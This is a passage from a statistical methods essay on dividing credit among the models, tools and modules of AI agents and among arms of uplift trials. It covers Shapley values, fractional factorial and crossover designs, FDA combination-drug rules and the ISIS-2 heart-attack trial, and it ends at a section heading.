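*More Is Not Always Better* computes exact Shapley values for five components by either including each one in the prompt or leaving it out. This works for a paragraph of planning advice but not for a language model, since an agent without one scores zero. Researchers can instead keep every position in the agent filled and use a different, usually weaker, model as the "off" setting. As with any swap of models, the shares then depend on which replacement the researchers pick.

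### Sixteen mixtures of Claude and Llama

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CapaBench, a set of more than 1,500 tasks for an agent with four modules, each a separate call to a language model with its own instructions. The planning module reads the task once and breaks it into steps. At each turn, the reasoning module uses the plan and the latest results to work out what to do next, and the action module turns that into a correctly formatted command. The reflection module runs only under certain conditions, such as after a failed command, and passes notes on what went wrong to the reasoning module. *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a peer-reviewed version of the study.

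By default, all four modules call a reference model, Llama 3 8B. To measure another model, Yang and colleagues substitute it for Llama in every possible combination of modules, from none to all four, which gives 16 arms. They score each arm by the share of tasks it solves and subtract the all-Llama score. They then use the Shapley formula to divide the gain among the modules. They chose Llama because it is cheap to run thousands of times and its moderate success rate leaves room for better models to show an improvement.

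The nine tested models are long out of date, but the method is still interesting. The team published all 16 scores for one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 algebra problems. In every arm, the agent had a calculator and a small search engine for math facts. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Other modules that Claude runs | Llama runs action | Claude runs action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 58.8 |
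| Planning | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| Reasoning | 38.0 | 69.6 |
| Reflection | 21.6 | 62.0 |
| Planning, reasoning | 42.0 | 78.0 |
| Planning, reflection | 21.2 | 64.8 |
| Reasoning, reflection | 38.8 | 80.0 |
| All three | 41.6 | 84.4 |

Here, the addition effect is the gain from moving one module from Llama to Claude while Llama runs the other three. The removal effect is the loss from moving one module from Claude to Llama while Claude runs the other three.

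| Module | Addition effect | Removal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | −3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Reasoning | 16.4 | 19.6 | 17.7 |
| Action | 37.2 | 42.8 | 39.8 |
| Reflection | 0.0 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Sum | 50.4 | 73.2 | 62.8 |

Apart from rounding, the Shapley values add up to 62.8 points, Claude's lead over Llama in this agent. They don't include Llama's own 21.6 points. Measuring Claude's lead takes only two arms, all-Claude and all-Llama, and the other 14 are needed only to divide it among the four modules. An evaluator who wants to know how much Claude adds over Llama therefore doesn't need the Shapley calculation, but it is useful to a developer who can afford a better model in only one or two modules.

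The action module has the largest share, and the worst arm in which Claude runs it (58.8) beats the best arm in which Llama does (42.0). That may be due as much to the module's position as to Claude. The other modules can affect the outcome only through the action module, so a weak model there spoils their work. *SkillShapley* similarly warns that in workflows resembling assembly lines, a large Shapley value can show that a step is structurally necessary rather than useful.

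Reflection adds nothing by itself but 10.4 points when Claude also runs reasoning and action. Yang and colleagues use it as an example of what ablating one module at a time can miss, because reflection helps only if the agent has produced something worth reflecting on. Such an ablation would take five arms instead of 16.

The small shares are not much larger than their standard errors. With 250 problems per arm, each score has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, and each Shapley value has a standard error of about 1.5 points if the errors in different arms are independent. Planning's share of 2.1 could easily be zero. Yang and colleagues describe the 18.4 percent with Claude planning alone as an improvement, but it is eight problems below the all-Llama score.

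### A stronger reference

The total that the Shapley shares add up to depends on the reference model. CapaBench includes a score for each tested model running all four modules, so we can calculate Claude's lead over each of the others on the algebra problems.

| Reference in all four modules | Its score (%) | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 8.0 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3 8B (the one used) | 21.6 | 62.8 |
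| Mixtral 8x7B | 39.2 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.6 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 67.2 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 86.8 | −2.4 |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the off position, the four shares would add up to 1.2 points, less than the standard error of a single share. With Qwen, they would add up to a negative number.

How the lead divides among the modules would change too. The team never ran mixtures of Claude and GPT-4o mini, so we can only estimate the split. If modules did not interact, the share of module $i$ for model $m$ with a new reference $r'$ would be its share with the old reference $r$ minus the new reference's own share:

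$$\phi_i(m \mid r') = \phi_i(m \mid r) - \phi_i(r' \mid r).$$

| Module | Claude, Llama as reference | GPT-4o mini, Llama as reference | Claude, GPT-4o mini as reference (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2.1 | 7.0 | −4.9 |
| Reasoning | 17.7 | 2.0 | 15.7 |
| Action | 39.8 | 31.3 | 8.5 |
| Reflection | 3.1 | 5.3 | −2.2 |

On this estimate, reasoning replaces action as Claude's most important module. GPT-4o mini handles most of what Llama got wrong in the action module, so Claude adds less there. The modules interact somewhat, so the figures are rough, but the change in order is plausible.

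Yang and colleagues tested one change of reference model, from Llama to GPT-3.5 Turbo, on robot cooperation tasks, and the sizes of the shares changed. Within each module, pairs of tested models kept the same order in 92 percent of cases for reasoning, 86 percent for action, 72 percent for planning and 58 percent for reflection. Chance alone would give 50 percent. The reported overall rate of 85 percent is higher than the average of the four rates, which is 77 percent.

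This check supports comparing models within a module, but it provides little evidence for comparing modules within a model, which is how most readers would use the shares. The formula above subtracts the same number from every model's share in a given module, so without interactions the order of the models could not change, even if the order of the modules reversed. A second check, in which OpenAI's o1-mini graded single steps from the algebra runs, has the same limit. The grades for the different models correlated with their Shapley values at 0.81 for planning, 0.77 for reasoning and 0.67 for action.

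### Keeping the model and removing the tools

*AgentSHAP* (Miriam Horovicz, Fiverr Labs) keeps one model, GPT-4o mini, in every run and removes tools from a set of eight, including a calculator, a stock-price lookup, a Wikipedia search and a hotel-booking service. Shapley shares can't show the contribution of a component that is present in every run, which is the model in *AgentSHAP* and the tools in CapaBench. Neither study can measure the interaction between model and tools, which requires arms that vary both.

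*AgentSHAP* also uses a different score. The agent answers a question with all its tools, then again with some of them missing. A second program converts both answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings, which is 1 for identical answers. The full set of tools therefore always scores 1, even if its answer is wrong.

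Eight tools have 256 possible subsets, and running them all for each question is expensive. Horovicz's method first runs the eight subsets that lack exactly one tool. It then draws random subsets, half as many as remain, which brings the total to about 130 runs per question. It estimates each tool's average gain with the usual Shapley weights.

The random draws may miss the arms with no tools or only one, even though the gain from adding a tool first carries an eighth of the weight in its Shapley value. *SkillShapley* avoids this by always running the empty set, the full set, each component alone and each set with one component missing before sampling any others.

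The shares are stable and mostly go to the expected tool. Across three repeats of nine questions with three tools, the sets of shares had an average similarity of 0.945. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as an alarm and a music player, the expected tool got an average share of 0.53 and the irrelevant ones got 0.07. The expected tool had the highest share on six of seven questions.

The shares measure influence on the answer, which can be harmful. Suppose an agent would answer a question correctly by itself, but a misleading search result leads it to a wrong answer. If the two answers have a similarity of 0.3, search gets a share of +0.7. If shares were based on correctness, search would get −1. The shares can also understate a tool's importance. A tool that corrects a single digit in a long answer may decide whether the task succeeds, but it gets a share near zero because the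 text hardly changes.

Horovicz's check on the shares doesn't address this problem. Removing the tool with the highest share lowered the quality of the answer by 0.67, and removing the one with the lowest share lowered it by 0.05. Quality here again means similarity to the original answer, so the result could look just as good if every answer were wrong. The runs with one tool removed were also among those used to compute the shares. Influence is reasonable to measure for debugging, because a developer may only want to know which tool shaped an answer. An evaluator of hazardous capabilities could keep the sampling method but would have to replace the similarity score with a grader that judges whether the task succeeded.

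### Two equal models

Suppose evaluators are testing model A, and a rival company already sells an equally good model B. Of the people who attempt a task, none succeed without a model, 50 percent succeed with A, 50 percent with B, and 50 percent with both.

| Measure of A | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Addition effect | 50 − 0 | 50 |
| Removal effect | 50 − 50 | 0 |
| Score with A minus score with B as reference | 50 − 50 | 0 |
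| Shapley value | ½ × 50 + ½ × 0 | 25 |

The numbers for B are the same. People in an uplift study may use outside models, with or without permission, so the evaluators need to know which of these numbers their trial measures.

The addition effect of 50 is A's effect for someone who has no other model. A trial measures it if nobody in the control group can use B. It is also the best guide to the effect A would have if B left the market or B's safeguards improved.

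Releasing A to people who already have B changes their success by 0 points, which is A's removal effect. A trial measures this effect if both groups can use B. It is the right number for deciding whether to release A today, but B's company can also claim a removal effect of 0 for its own model, even though the two models together raise success by 50 points.

The Shapley value of 25 splits those 50 points equally. It would suit a question about responsibility, such as how two companies should split the cost of monitoring for misuse, because the shares add up to the total. *Shapley values* (2019), a blog post about crediting several contributors, supports the method with situations where comparing the world with and without each party gives paradoxical results.

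For two components, the Shapley value also has a concrete interpretation. If a fraction $q$ of people already have B, the average effect of giving everyone A is

$$(1-q)\times 50 + q \times 0 = 50\,(1-q).$$

At $q = 0.5$ this is 25, so the Shapley value equals the uplift in a population where half the people already have the rival model. A trial in which half the control group secretly used B would also yield about 25. An evaluator who can estimate $q$ should use that estimate, because the Shapley value's one half isn't based on real-world data. If 90 percent of likely attackers already have B, the effect of A is 5 points. In Active Site's laboratory trial, about 5 percent of the internet group admitted to some AI use, which would lower a true uplift of 50 points to about 47 if all of them had gained the full benefit.

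Models used together can sometimes do what neither can do alone. In that case, A's removal effect would be above zero even though A and B are equally good.

### Combinations that no one would use

Much of the criticism of Shapley values concerns a different use, explaining a program's prediction by dividing credit among its inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic rules behind the method don't match what people want from an explanation, and recommends it only in narrow settings where the result has a clear interpretation. According to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the method can give zero to an input that matters and a positive share to one that doesn't, partly because the average includes sets of inputs that it should leave out.

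This criticism applies less to studies of agents, because researchers can run every combination. Yang and colleagues emphasize that each of their 16 arms is a working agent. But in half of the orders averaged to get Claude's share for reasoning, Claude takes over reasoning while Llama still runs the action module, a mixture with little practical use.

How much harm this does depends on the interactions. It makes little difference for reasoning on the algebra problems, where the share is 17.7 and the removal effect is 19.6. But for the two equal models, A's whole share comes from a world without B, which no longer exists. Suppose a regulator can block either A or a third model, which raises success at another hazardous task by 10 points and has no rival. A looks more important because its Shapley value is 25 and the third model's is 10. But blocking A would achieve nothing, because B would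 still be available, while blocking the third model would prevent the full 10-point increase.

The simplest reply is to include whatever people already have in the baseline and calculate shares only for the components still under decision. If B is in the baseline, A is the only component left and its share is zero. *Agents that Matter* (2026) defines another option, the Myerson value, which uses a map of which agents can communicate and gives no credit for cooperation between agents that can't reach each other. It excludes impossible teams but still counts workable teams that nobody would pick.

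### Duplicates

A model's Shapley value can fall when other models enter the market, even if the model itself is unchanged. A's share is 25 points when there are two equal models, 16.7 when there are three, and 5 when there are ten. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves, for identical attempts at a problem, that duplicates split their group's value equally. A company could therefore make its model look less important by counting more rivals, although the model would still add 50 points for someone who had nothing else.

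Duplicates from the same owner have the opposite effect. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that in games where the players' contributions overlap, a player who splits into two identical copies never lowers its total and can raise it. If the company behind A releases an identical copy, its two models together get 33.3 points instead of the 25 that A got alone, and B falls to 16.7.

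Defenders of Shapley shares reply that clones should get equal shares, and that leaving one out at a time is worse. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which every agent has a clone. Removing one agent doesn't hurt performance because its clone does the same work, so leaving one out gives the agent no credit. In one case with overlapping agents, the reference calculation gave three agents 3, 11 and 0, while leaving one out gave 0, 8 and 0. Leaving out one step at a time also produced many ties in *SkillShapley*, partly because each arm attempted only three tasks and so could get only four possible scores.

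Evaluators can treat clones equally without letting their number distort the result by using the Owen value, also defined in *Agents that Matter*. It divides the total among groups of components, then divides each group's share among its members. The table shows several rules applied to A, its copy and B. The Banzhaf value is another name for a component's main effect.

| Rule | A | Copy of A | B | Sum |
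|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50 |
| Banzhaf value | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Owen value, A grouped with its copy | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |

Under the Banzhaf value, A's company keeps the total of 25 it had before the copy, but B's share drops by half and the shares no longer add up to 50. The Owen value leaves B at 25 and still divides the whole 50 points, but someone has to choose the groups. Grouping by company gives the result in the table, while putting all three models in a single group gives the Shapley value again. Evaluators should choose the groups before they see the scores.

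These choices make little difference when the components do separate jobs. In hierarchical agent systems, *Agent That Matters* (a different paper with a nearly identical title) reports that leaving out one agent at a time was a reliable stand-in for both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. It also reports that ablating an agent within the prompt was not a faithful substitute for removing it and used many more tokens. To find out whether two models are duplicates, evaluators can add one arm in which both are off. For the two equal models, the score stays the same when either one is removed but drops by 50 points when both are.

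## Running fewer arms: half designs and staged designs

Checking whether two models duplicate each other takes only one extra arm, but running every combination of components takes many more. Suppose a planned uplift study can switch four components on or off: the model under test (M), search (S), code execution (C) and a second model (B). Covering every combination would take 16 arms, more than most human trials could fill. Evaluators can instead run part of the grid, run the whole grid with agents and a few arms with people, or have each participant work under several conditions.

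### Half of sixteen arms

A fractional factorial design runs a balanced subset of the combinations. To build an eight-arm half, write +1 for a switch that is on and −1 for one that is off. Run all eight combinations of M, S and C, and set the second model by the product of the other three:

$$b = m \times s \times c.$$

If M, S and C are all off, the product is −1 and B is off. If exactly one of them is on, the product is +1 and B is on. The rule selects the eight arms in which an even number of switches is on. The table lists all 16 arms with invented success rates (in percent) for two situations.

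| Switches on | In the half? | If M and S interact | If C and B interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 15 | 15 |
| M, S | Yes | 45 | 45 |
| M, C | Yes | 35 | 35 |
| M, B | Yes | 35 | 35 |
| S, C | Yes | 35 | 35 |
| S, B | Yes | 35 | 35 |
| C, B | Yes | 45 | 45 |
| All four | Yes | 75 | 75 |
| M | No | 20 | 30 |
| S | No | 20 | 30 |
| C | No | 30 | 20 |
| B | No | 30 | 20 |
| M, S, C | No | 60 | 50 |
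| M, S, B | No | 60 | 50 |
| M, C, B | No | 50 | 60 |
| S, C, B | No | 50 | 60 |

In the third column, the model adds 5 points for people without search and 25 for people with it, while code execution and the second model each add 15 points in every arm. In the fourth column, the model adds 15 points for everyone, and the interaction is between code execution and the second model instead. The eight arms of the half design have the same scores in both columns.

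This follows from multiplying both sides of the rule by $c$, which gives $bc = ms$ because $c^2 = 1$. Within the half, M and S therefore match (both on or both off) exactly when C and B match. The interaction formula compares arms where two switches match with arms where they differ, so it gives 20 points for both pairs. By the same argument, the M×C interaction is aliased with S×B, and M×B with S×C. Each main effect estimate also includes the three-way interaction of the other switches.

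Statisticians grade these designs by resolution, a measure of which interactions can be confused, according to *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025). Pairwise interactions stay separate from each other in a half design with five switches, which has resolution V, but not in one with four, which has resolution IV.

The aliasing doesn't matter if evaluators only want the model's average effect, which is 15 points in both columns. But a release decision depends on the model's effect on people who already have search, which is 25 points in one column and 15 in the other. The aliasing therefore nearly always matters for release decisions, unless evaluators have independent reasons to rule out an interaction between code execution and the second model.

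Such grounds can be hard to find. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, ran a half of this kind on an agent that writes input files for simulators. Its four components were a documentation search, a cheat sheet in the prompt, a validator the agent could call, and a check that stopped it from finishing with an invalid file. The validator and the final check probably overlap because they run the same test, and the search and the cheat sheet probably overlap because both supply the simulator's vocabulary. The half mixes these two interactions, and both are plausible. Ho and colleagues also ran the arm predicted to be best from the half's results, which was not in the half itself, and this is a sensible check on that one prediction.

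Evaluators can remove the aliasing by running the other eight arms later. If they assume that no three switches interact, three extra arms (M alone, S alone and C alone) are enough. Or they can keep the second model on, or off, in every arm and use the eight arms for a full factorial of M, S and C, which is probably the better choice if nobody needs to know the second model's effect.

A half design also needs fewer arms but not fewer participants. According to *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026), Pashley and Bind proved in 2023 that a fraction and a full design with the same number of participants are equally precise if every effect is the same for everyone. With 400 volunteers, 16 arms of 25 would estimate the main effects about as well as eight arms of 50, and would keep the interactions separate. The half design is therefore worth using mainly when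 each arm is expensive to set up, for example because it needs its own laboratory equipment or software.

### Gaps nobody planned

Aliasing can also arise by accident. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, many scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, so their results can't show whether a scaffold is good in general or just suits that benchmark. Hardy and colleagues could estimate both kinds of effect only because one scaffold ran on eight benchmarks and a second shared scaffold connects AssistantBench to the rest. For the scaffolds that ran on one benchmark, the estimates depend on the statistical model's assumptions.

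Missing arms are also a problem for a fraction, especially a small one. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, planned 242 configurations. Limits on the rate of model calls and the need to reset the database between groups of runs cut this to 167, and one factor lost one of its four levels. The study could still estimate main effects and 28 pairwise interactions. By contrast, the eight-arm half needs all eight scores to estimate its eight quantities (the average, four main effects and three mixed interactions), so losing one arm means they can't all be estimated separately.

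### A half design tested on 32 known scores

We can test the method on the 32 scores for the 8B model in *More Is Not Always Better* by discarding half of them and checking which estimates from the other half are wrong. One half covers the agents with an odd number of components, which are the five with a single component, the ten with three and the full agent.

| Component | Main effect, 16 arms | Main effect, all 32 arms |
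|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.158 | 0.162 |
| Reasoning | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Reflection | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Memory | −0.016 | −0.019 |
| Planning | −0.051 | −0.033 |

The half design gives every effect the same sign as the full grid, and a developer would conclude from either that tools matter far more than anything else and that planning does harm. The half design's largest error is overstating the loss from planning by about 50 percent. The discarded 16 arms alone would have given −0.016. The two halves give different estimates because each mixes planning's effect with the four-way interaction of the other components, which is added in one half and subtracted in the other. That interaction may be only noise, since a main effect estimated from 16 arms has a standard error of about 0.02 if each arm's score varies by about 0.04 between seeds.

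The same test on the 70B model's scores gives 0.301 against 0.316 for tools and −0.030 against −0.019 for planning. The sign for memory is wrong (0.003 against −0.005), but the effect is too small to matter.

The interactions hold up much less well. With five components, the half mixes each pair's interaction with the three-way interaction of the remaining components.

| Pair | Interaction, 16 arms | Interaction, all 32 arms | Trio mixed in |
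|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and memory | 0.067 | 0.018 | Tools, reasoning, reflection |
| Reasoning and reflection | 0.058 | 0.031 | Planning, tools, memory |
| Planning and reflection | 0.043 | 0.015 | Tools, memory, reasoning |
| Tools and memory | −0.012 | −0.019 | Planning, reasoning, reflection |

In the half design, the strongest interaction is between planning and memory, so a developer might conclude that these two components, which do harm separately, do less harm together. In the full grid, that interaction is about a quarter as large. The extra 0.049 in the half design comes from the combination of tools, reasoning and reflection, whose reported synergy shrank when more seeds were run. The half design has therefore attributed a lucky score in one of those arms to planning and memory.

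No two arms of the half differ in only one component. The bare agent and all five agents with four components are missing, so we can't directly measure the effect of adding a component to the bare agent or removing one from the full agent, and we can't compute exact Shapley values. Estimating any of these requires a model that assumes the higher-order interactions are zero. The four-switch half has the same gap. It has an arm with M and S but none with S alone, so it lacks the direct comparison needed for a release decision.

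Repeating the runs doesn't separate effects that the half design confounds. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used this same half to test five changes to the design and training of small language models, and trained each selected combination with two seeds. The 15 measured effects had a correlation of 0.996 between seeds. The interaction between an attention gate and a new optimizer was 0.011 with one seed and 0.012 with the other, well above the noise. But it could just as well be the joint effect of the other three changes, and more seeds wouldn't settle which it is. The gate had almost no effect on average, but we can't tell from the study whether removing it from the full recipe would help, because Sengupta never trained the model with only the other four changes.

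Repetition did correct the noise estimate. With one seed per arm, all 16 scores are used to calculate 16 estimates, which leaves no spare data for measuring noise. Sengupta first guessed the noise from the spread of the effects, which gave a figure about six times too large and hid several real effects.

### All arms with agents, a few with people

In a staged design, evaluators run every combination with agents alone, then use the results to choose a few arms to test with people. Agent runs are cheap enough to fill all 16 arms, although the arms with both models off need a weak stand-in model. If the agent results suggested an interaction between M and S in the invented example, a trial with four arms (none, M, S, and both) would measure that interaction in people. It would find an interaction of 20 points in one column of the table and zero in the other, whereas the eight-arm half design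 could not tell the two columns apart.

This plan assumes that the components matter to people in roughly the way they matter to agents. For choosing arms, it is enough that combinations that looked unimportant with agents are also unimportant with people. Either assumption could fail, because people bring their own judgment about search results, and someone who can't program may get nothing from code execution that an agent uses constantly. In the computer trial, novices who had models scored far below the best model working alone on the molecular biology test.

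Arms chosen with one agent don't carry over reliably to another. Tools alone was the best of the 8B model's 32 arms but ranked fifteenth of the 16 arms with tools for the 70B model. Both rankings come from a single seed. The choice of agent can also completely hide a component's benefit. In *HEPTABENCH*, Menzo, Roman and colleagues (2026) gave agents eight particle-physics calculations, ten times each. Specialized physics tools raised the number of fully correct runs by Claude Haiku 4.5 from 6 to 63 out of 80, while GPT-5.5 got all 80 right without them. Evaluators who used GPT-5.5 for the agent stage would see no benefit from the tools and drop them from the human trial, although novices might benefit from them as Haiku did.

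For a hazardous task, wrongly dropping an arm is more serious than wrongly keeping one, because nobody would then find out that people do well in it. The human stage should therefore include at least one arm that looked unimportant with agents, to test whether agent results predict human results. It should also include search alone and search with the model, whatever their rank in the agent stage, because the release decision depends on them. The arms that rank highest with agents will do so partly by luck, so the human stage should use new tasks.

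### Participants as their own controls

People's abilities vary widely, which adds noise to comparisons between groups. If each participant works both with and without the model, these differences cancel out and the trial needs fewer people. The ten novices who answered written questions in the computer trial worked this way.

The weakness is carry-over, because what a person learns in one condition affects performance in the next. Suppose a model adds 20 points, practice adds 5 points in the second session, and having used the model in the first session adds another 10 points to later work without it. Half the participants start without the model and half with it.

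| Order | First session | Second session | With model minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without, then with | 30 | 55 | 25 |
| With, then without | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The average difference is 15 points, although the true effect is 20. Writing $\tau$ for the model's effect, $\pi$ for practice and $\lambda$ for carry-over, the estimate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\tau+\pi)+(\tau-\pi-\lambda)\big]=\tau-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}.$$

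Reversing the order for half the participants cancels the practice effect but leaves half of the carry-over. Comparing only the first sessions gives the right answer (50 − 30 = 20), but it discards half the data and defeats the purpose of the design. Carry-over can also have the opposite sign. If people who have grown used to a model make less effort without it, the trial would overstate the model's effect.

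Adding conditions makes this harder to fix. With four conditions, numbered 1 to 4, the orders 1-2-4-3, 2-3-1-4, 3-4-2-1 and 4-1-3-2 put each condition in each position once and right after each other condition once. That balances effects that carry over only into the next session. But someone who learns from a chatbot how to keep cells alive will still know it in every later session, so this design suits short, unrelated questions much better than laboratory skills.

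A mixed layout avoids much of the problem. Evaluators assign each person to work with or without the model for the whole study, and switch search or code execution on and off between tasks, so nobody works without the model after learning from it. Evaluators still compare each person's scores with and without search, so differences in ability cancel out when they estimate the interaction between model and search, which is the hardest quantity to measure. People can also retain what they learn from search, though probably less than they would from a model that answers their questions.

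### What the guidance says

None of the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for a factorial design, and none covers participants who serve as their own controls. The closest advice is to keep the conditions identical except for AI access and to avoid bundling AI with other changes, such as a better interface. A trial that follows this advice exactly has two arms and measures the model's effect at only one setting of the other tools.

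The guidelines list participants' use of web search or other AI tools alongside the assigned one as a threat, because the result then can't be credited to the assigned tool. A factorial design would assign access to those tools and measure their effects. The guidelines recommend testing interactions between AI access and groups of people, such as novices and experts, but not between tools. Their closest advice on carry-over is to check how much results depend on learning and task order. This caution may be partly due to cost, since interactions need much larger samples than main effects.

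For agents, the position paper on disclosing the harness, discussed earlier, goes further and sets a minimum of two models in two scaffolds on the same tasks. Menzo and colleagues apply the same idea to models and tools. They divide an agent evaluation into six factors (task, supplied material, model, scaffold, tools and provider) and give an example study that varies the model and the tools while holding the other four fixed. The smallest such grid has four cells, and their own physics calculations fill three of them.

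| Model | Built-in tools | With physics tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 80 | 63 of 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 of 80 | Not run |

GPT-5.5 already had a perfect score, so the tools could not have raised it. They therefore add at least 71 percentage points more for Haiku than for GPT-5.5, even though the fourth cell is missing. This conclusion depends on the perfect score. In most studies, or on harder tasks, estimating the interaction would require the fourth cell.

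The rows differ in scaffold as well as model, because Haiku ran in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex. Haiku's instructions told it to use the physics tools when it had them, so the 71-point gain includes the effect of that instruction.

A second set of runs covers every combination of system and tool access. Four systems (two Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT models in Codex) each attempted a long physics calculation five times with the specialized tools and five times without. The tools raised the average score of all four, and the number of runs that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 rose from 3 of 20 to 20 of 20. The size of the gain is somewhat uncertain because the tools and the reference answers share part of their code. Developer and scaffold are also still aliased, since no Claude model ran in Codex and no GPT model ran in Claude Code. Menzo and colleagues told only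 the GPT models to prefer the specialized tools where they applied, because those models had ignored them in preliminary runs. A difference between the two families in how much the tools helped could therefore come from the models, the scaffolds or that instruction.

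## What drug regulators and AI rules ask about one component

American drug regulators recommend factorial designs to companies that combine new medicines. A patient who takes two drugs risks the side effects of both, so a company that wants to sell the pair has to show that each one does some good. AI rules raise a similar question about a model that people use with other tools, but most don't define the comparison, and the guidelines for AI uplift trials don't call for factorial designs.

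### The rule for combination drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows a company to combine two or more drugs in a single dosage form, such as a pill, when each "makes a contribution to the claimed effects" and the doses make the combination safe and effective for a significant group of patients who need the drugs together. This rule is section 300.50 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Fixed-combination prescription drugs for humans* (2025). The FDA's regulations had the same opening words in 2001.

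The rule doesn't define a contribution, set a minimum size for it or name a trial design. The natural test is whether the combination beats each drug alone, which measures removal effects. A test of addition effects would pass a pill that combines two interchangeable painkillers, because each works alone and so has a large addition effect. But a patient who takes both gets no more relief than from one, and has the side effects of both. The pill fails the natural test because both removal effects are zero.

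The regulation also lists two special cases. In the first, a company adds an ingredient to make the main drug safer or more effective. That ingredient may do nothing by itself, in which case its addition effect is zero and only its removal effect shows its value. In the second, a company adds an ingredient to discourage abuse of the main drug. That ingredient doesn't have to treat anything, so its addition and removal effects would both be zero in a trial that measured only recovery.

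### The arms that the FDA expects

The FDA's *Development of Cancer Drugs for Use in Novel Combination* (2025) applies this idea to new pairs of cancer drugs. The FDA still listed it as a draft in late July 2026, and it doesn't bind companies. It uses the term "contribution of effect" for what a company must show, which is each drug's contribution to the overall treatment effect.

The draft highly recommends a randomized factorial trial wherever one is feasible. Patients get the combination, the first drug alone, the second drug alone, or the standard treatment (if that isn't already one of the two drugs). With the standard treatment as the baseline, these four arms show the effect of adding each drug, the effect of removing it from the combination, and the interaction between the two drugs.

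The draft doesn't cover "add-on" trials, in which everyone gets a drug already approved for the disease and some patients also get a new one. Most AI uplift trials have the same form. Everyone gets the web and some people also get a model, so these trials can't show whether the web still matters once people have a model.

### Aspirin, streptokinase, both or neither

A heart-attack trial from the 1980s shows what the four arms can measure. *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (ISIS-2 Collaborative Group, 1988) reported on 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals. Streptokinase dissolves blood clots, and aspirin makes new ones less likely. Earlier trials of clot-dissolving drugs had been too small to give consistent results, and the only randomized trial of aspirin during a heart attack had tested a single tablet. Each patient in ISIS-2 received a one-hour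 infusion of streptokinase or a placebo, and a month of aspirin or placebo tablets. Doctors could add any other treatment they thought necessary, so ordinary care continued in every arm.

The table shows deaths from vascular causes in the first five weeks. The ISIS-2 group reports the first and last rows directly, and the middle rows follow by subtraction from the totals for each drug.

| Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Death rate (%) |
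|---|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 4,300 | 568 | 13.21 |
| Aspirin only | 4,295 | 461 | 10.73 |
| Streptokinase only | 4,300 | 448 | 10.42 |
| Both drugs | 4,292 | 343 | 7.99 |

Write $d$ for the death rate, with A for aspirin and S for streptokinase. The interaction is

$$d(AS)-d(A)-d(S)+d(\varnothing) = 7.99-10.73-10.42+13.21 = 0.05 \text{ points}.$$

The drugs together prevent almost exactly as many deaths as the sum of what each prevents alone, so different ways of dividing the credit give nearly the same result. The next table shows this in deaths prevented per 100 patients.

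| Drug | Addition effect | Removal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 2.48 | 2.43 | 2.45 |
| Streptokinase | 2.79 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| Sum | 5.27 | 5.17 | 5.22 |

A trial of both drugs against neither would have found the same total of 5.22, but it couldn't have ruled out that one drug produced the whole effect. That matters because streptokinase caused about 3 extra bleeds requiring transfusion per 1,000 patients, while aspirin caused no detectable increase. When a trial estimates the effects separately, a doctor can weigh each drug's benefit against its harm.

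The estimated interaction of 0.05 points doesn't prove that the drugs act independently, because its standard error is about 0.94 points. The 95 percent interval runs from −1.8 to 1.9, so even with 17,000 patients, we can't exclude an interaction three-quarters as large as aspirin's own effect. The scale makes little difference here. If the drugs' effects on the death rate multiplied instead of adding, we would expect 8.5 percent of patients to die with both drugs. The observed 8.0 percent is a little lower, but the difference is well within the noise.

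The drugs do seem to interact on a different outcome. Streptokinase alone raised the rate of second heart attacks in hospital from 2.9 to 3.8 percent. The rate was 1.9 percent with aspirin alone and 1.8 percent with both drugs. Aspirin therefore prevented 1 second heart attack per 100 patients without streptokinase and 2 per 100 with it. This interaction of 1 point is about twice its standard error, which would be weak evidence if it came from a search through many outcomes. The evidence is stronger here because the ISIS-2 group had named this question in advance as one that the factorial design could answer. The interaction also has a plausible mechanism, since clot-dissolving treatment makes platelets more active and aspirin counteracts that. A finding of "no interaction" should name the outcome, because two components can still interact on other outcomes.

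The ISIS-2 group also warned that searching for interactions can easily turn up patterns produced by chance. When they divided the patients by star sign, aspirin appeared to do slight harm to those born under Gemini or Libra and to cut the odds of death by 28 percent for everyone else. Aspirin's apparent effect differed about as much between patients with and without diabetes, and between those with and without an earlier heart attack.

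### When an arm can't run

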